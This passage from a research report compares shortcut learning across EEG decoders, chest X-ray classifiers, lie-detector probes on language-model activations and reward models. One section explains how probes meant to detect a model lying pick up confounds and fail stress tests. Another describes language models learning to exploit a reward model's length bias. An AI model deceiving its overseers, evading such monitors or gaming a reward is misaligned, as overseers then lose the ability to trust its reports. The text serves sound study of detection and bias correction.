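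Without labels, researchers first have to find the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes methods that summarise what a model has learned across a whole dataset, so that experts can identify a shortcut before correcting it. This is harder with EEG than with images, because a person can see that a bird is on water but usually can't tell from a voltage trace whether a small change in gamma power came from the jaw.

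Other methods treat the trials that an ordinary model gets wrong as the exceptions and give them more weight. This is reasonable when the model is nearly always right. But when a decoder is only 60% accurate, many of its errors come from noise or inattention.

Benchmarks can make these methods look more practical than they are. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, the planted marks were balanced across classes in both the test and validation images. Researchers use the validation images to choose settings. Someone who doesn't know what the confound is can't build such a validation set. Choosing settings by average accuracy on ordinary data would tend to favour the shortcut again.

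Ludwig and colleagues avoid group labels by having a person choose which of their network's separate components to keep. This is similar to retraining a network's last layer with most of its inputs removed. The method depends on the person recognising which components come from the brain. Their classifier also learned sleep stages from few labelled examples.

No training method can help if the headset user clenches their jaw at every "push", because the recordings then contain no trials in which muscle tension and the label disagree. The user would have to record new trials, some with a slack jaw during "push" and some with a tight jaw during neutral. Removing the shortcut also lowers accuracy. When muscle tension is unrelated to the label, the best decoder in the two-feature example does not use it and scores 59.9%, down from 84.9%. A company that compares the two versions on ordinary users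 would see only that the new one is worse.

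## Field studies: shortcuts in X-ray and language-model classifiers

Classifiers trained on public X-ray collections took shortcuts, even though radiologists can see signs of disease in X-rays and the collections contain more than 100,000 images. This suggests that shortcuts are not just a result of weak signals and small datasets, which are common in EEG research.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The researchers trained a convolutional network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It reached an AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect)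 of 0.931 on new patients from the same two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data but only 20% of the others. A rule that ranked images by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One cue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Cropping it out would not have hidden the hospital, because about 36 of 49 regions in an average NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

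Testing the pneumonia network on one hospital at a time removes the advantage of recognising the hospital. Its AUC was then 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, well below its 0.931 on the pooled images. This check can be run on existing data if there is a record of where each image came from.

Zech and colleagues then varied the confound deliberately. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%:

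| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on images from the hospitals it was trained on. The drop in performance at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide.

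Restricting the data to one hospital doesn't solve the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

### Swapping the markers on COVID-19 images

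During the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive images, many taken from scientific publications, and negatives from the NIH collection. A network trained on it lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, also performed well on images from its own source but poorly on images from other sources.

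Saliency maps highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side. To test whether the network used them, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these changed the output as much. The network used the markers in these two images, but we can't tell from one pair how much of its overall score came from them.

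DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could still recognise from an unfamiliar hospital's images a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new one, a network that relies on it will pass the test, just as an EEG decoder that relies on jaw tension can pass a test on new people.

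### Beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose two labels with no medical basis in a knee X-ray: whether people drank beer and whether they ate refried beans. They trained networks on more than 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The predictions were surprisingly accurate. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double edged sword in medical research* lists race, gender, city and the model of X-ray machine as the cues the networks used.

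An implausible label, such as beer drinking for a knee X-ray, works as a control, much like the watermelon recordings, because the score shows how well a network can predict from confounds alone. The control is imperfect because a knee can reveal a person's sex, and men and women may differ in how much beer they drink. The researchers tried to remove the cues, with little success. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill explains that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had not used before.

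### Does the network use what it encodes?

A network may contain information about a patient's age without using it for the diagnosis. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, devised a way to distinguish the two. They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and added a second output that estimated the patient's age. They scaled the effect of the age output on the layers that both outputs shared. A positive scale made those layers encode age more strongly, and a negative scale more weakly. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 scales.

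To measure the encoding, the researchers froze each network's shared layers and trained a new output to predict age from them. The average error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only on age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the mean. They measured unfairness by how much the rates of true and false positives changed with age. If a network takes a shortcut through age, weaker encoding should make it fairer, so age error and unfairness should be negatively correlated:

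| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | removed | 0.12, not significant |

The test result changed with the strength of the confound, as it should. Measuring only how strongly the networks encoded age would have been misleading. Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

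Brown and colleagues also tested a classifier of skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The classifier encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older people. But changing the age encoding did not reliably change this unfairness (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07), so the researchers concluded that a shortcut was not the cause. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because they had treated a correlation of −0.22 in the X-ray data as a sign of a shortcut.

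One study of medical classifiers uses a narrower definition of a shortcut than this report does. Age can affect the risk of disease, so the study counts age's influence on a classifier as a shortcut only if it makes the classifier less fair without making it much more accurate. Researchers could adapt this definition to EEG by replacing age with jaw tension, measured by a muscle electrode, and fairness with accuracy on trials where jaw tension points to the wrong label.

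### Current medical imaging models

Newer models have larger training sets, but some of the old confounds remain. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a drain, so a drain in an X-ray often means that someone has already made the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older network whose AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. For MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text, the paper reports 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

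The smaller gap does not show that MedCLIP ignores drains. A classifier could add a fixed amount to its score whenever it detected a drain without changing its AUC within each group, because all the scores in a group would shift equally. The drain labels were also unreliable. Another network had labeled the images without pneumothorax, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected contained a drain despite being labeled as having none.

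In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease to a real chest X-ray and measured how existing models' predictions for other diseases changed. Adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points even in Ark+, the least affected model. Part of this rise may be correct, since radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show most other conditions.

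When Cooke and colleagues included edited images in training, AUC on outside datasets improved by 1% to 11% for five of six diseases. But each edited image had only one added disease, which introduced a new, weaker correlation, and the retrained model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

Models that answer written questions about X-rays can also use the question itself as a shortcut. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested a close equivalent of the artifact-only decoder, a medical language model that answered 2,548 yes-or-no questions without the images. It scored 55.3%. Two models that received the images did worse, at 47.9% and 46.6%, and one of them answered "yes" to every question. The best model that received the images scored 68.8%.

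The researchers tested whether a model used the image by keeping the question and swapping in another patient's X-ray. In the four systems that did use it, an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis changed 48% to 60% of the originally correct answers, while one with the same diagnosis changed 18% to 26%. The same-diagnosis swap was a control for how often answers change merely because the picture is different. The systems evidently responded to the disease, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the swap added or removed it.

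In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. It beat every leading image model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. When they removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models from 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. That share includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that falls from 60% to 45% on four-choice questions keeps 75% of its accuracy but only 57% of its advantage over chance. The text-only result, like the score of an artifact-only decoder, does not show what a model relies on when it receives the image.

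### Probes for truth and lies

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether the model's answer is true. Most probes are linear, like the logistic regression used on EEG band power. Researchers hope to use probes to detect when a model is lying.

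To collect examples, they often instruct the model to be honest in some conversations and to deceive in others. The instruction then becomes a confound. If each instruction appears in half of the examples, it matches whether the model lied at a rate of

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d],

where d_h is how often the model lies when told to be honest and d_d how often it lies when told to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls a rate of 1 perfect aliasing. If the model lies in 5% of the honest conversations and 90% of the deceptive ones, the rate is 92.5%, and only 7.5% of the examples can teach a probe the difference between lying and receiving an instruction to lie.

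Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on three language models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. To make the instruction useless as a cue, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same description of the character. Many of the probes failed to separate the two. The researchers then built three datasets that set truth against a suspected confound:

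| Suspected confound | How the test opposes it to truth |
|---|---|
| How probable the answer is | examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one |
| What the character believes | the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief but need not express it |
| Following instructions | the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]" |

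Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three, but von Klinski and colleagues had trained it partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, so the third test partly resembled its training data. Some failures also depend on what counts as a lie. The researchers compare each answer with what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that tracks the beliefs of a character the model is playing fails by that standard, but it might suit someone who wants to know whether an answer is sincere within the role.

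A simpler control is to reword the questions. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a direction in the activations that separated honest from dishonest models with an AUC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrased questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models tested, because the direction depended largely on the wording of the training questions.

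Other probes depend less on wording. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17 times the variance between versions of the same answer. However, those versions only added openings such as "Simply put", a much milder change than rewriting a question. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe that uses the model's reply to a follow-up question about its honesty. Two other phrasings of that question lowered median balanced accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.79. But the researchers trained a new probe for each phrasing, so the result shows that the method works with several wordings, but not that a trained probe still works when the wording changes.

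### Reward models that favour long answers

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer, and developers use these scores to train language models. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula for the probability that answer A is preferred to answer B:

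P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If a reward model adds 0.5 points for length, it predicts that people will choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.37 between score and answer length for three reward models. This alone doesn't establish a shortcut, because a longer answer may be more complete. The hard setting of the RM-Bench benchmark is a stronger control because, according to *BiasReducer* (2026), the better answer has the plainer style. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models choose at close to chance in this setting.

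Corrections can fail in the same way as in the knee study. In *One Bias After Another*, a correction for length raised one model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 on unfamiliar data and made no significant difference in two others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias redirects training towards others that also carry some information about quality. It cites experiments in which balancing the length of the training answers more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

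The effect of a biased reward model also grows when a language model is trained to raise the scores it gives. The language model learns to write longer answers, and a slight preference for length in the original data can become a strong one. The two EEG users who steered a cursor with their facial muscles adapted to a scoring rule similarly.

### Measured and guessed confounds

EEG researchers can measure muscle activity directly with an electrode on the jaw. For X-rays, hospital records usually include the patient's age and where the scan was taken, but someone has to label the drains, and nobody at first thought to check for inverted colours. Text length is even easier to measure than muscle activity because a program can count characters exactly. But von Klinski and colleagues had to suspect that probes were detecting obedience before they could build a test for it. *Debiasing Reward Models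 by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that most corrections for reward models also require researchers to identify the particular bias first.

Automated searches can reduce the guesswork. *UNMASK* describes a search through pairs of preferred and rejected answers that found length and formatting cues without being told to look for them. In the safety questions, one kind of apologetic refusal was an almost certain sign of which answer people had preferred. The search examined the data and did not test a reward model on these cues, so it found confounds but did not show that a model used them as shortcuts. It can also find only the kinds of feature it can express.

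EEG has an advantage only for confounds that an electrode can record. A jaw electrode does not reveal that all trials of one class came last, or that every viewer watched the same 15 videos. Researchers had to think of those possibilities, as they did with X-rays and text.

X-rays and text are easier to alter than EEG recordings. A researcher can move a marker from one X-ray to another, or reword a question without changing its meaning, and then test the trained classifier on the result. The nearest equivalent in EEG is to paralyse a volunteer to stop muscle activity.

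The comparison with muscle activity is weakest where the confound is relevant to the classifier's task. Muscle activity is never brain activity, so if researchers remove the muscle signal cleanly, a decoder meant to detect brain signals loses nothing it should use. But age affects the risk of many diseases, and some questions need a long answer, so a classifier that ignored age or length completely could be worse at its intended task.
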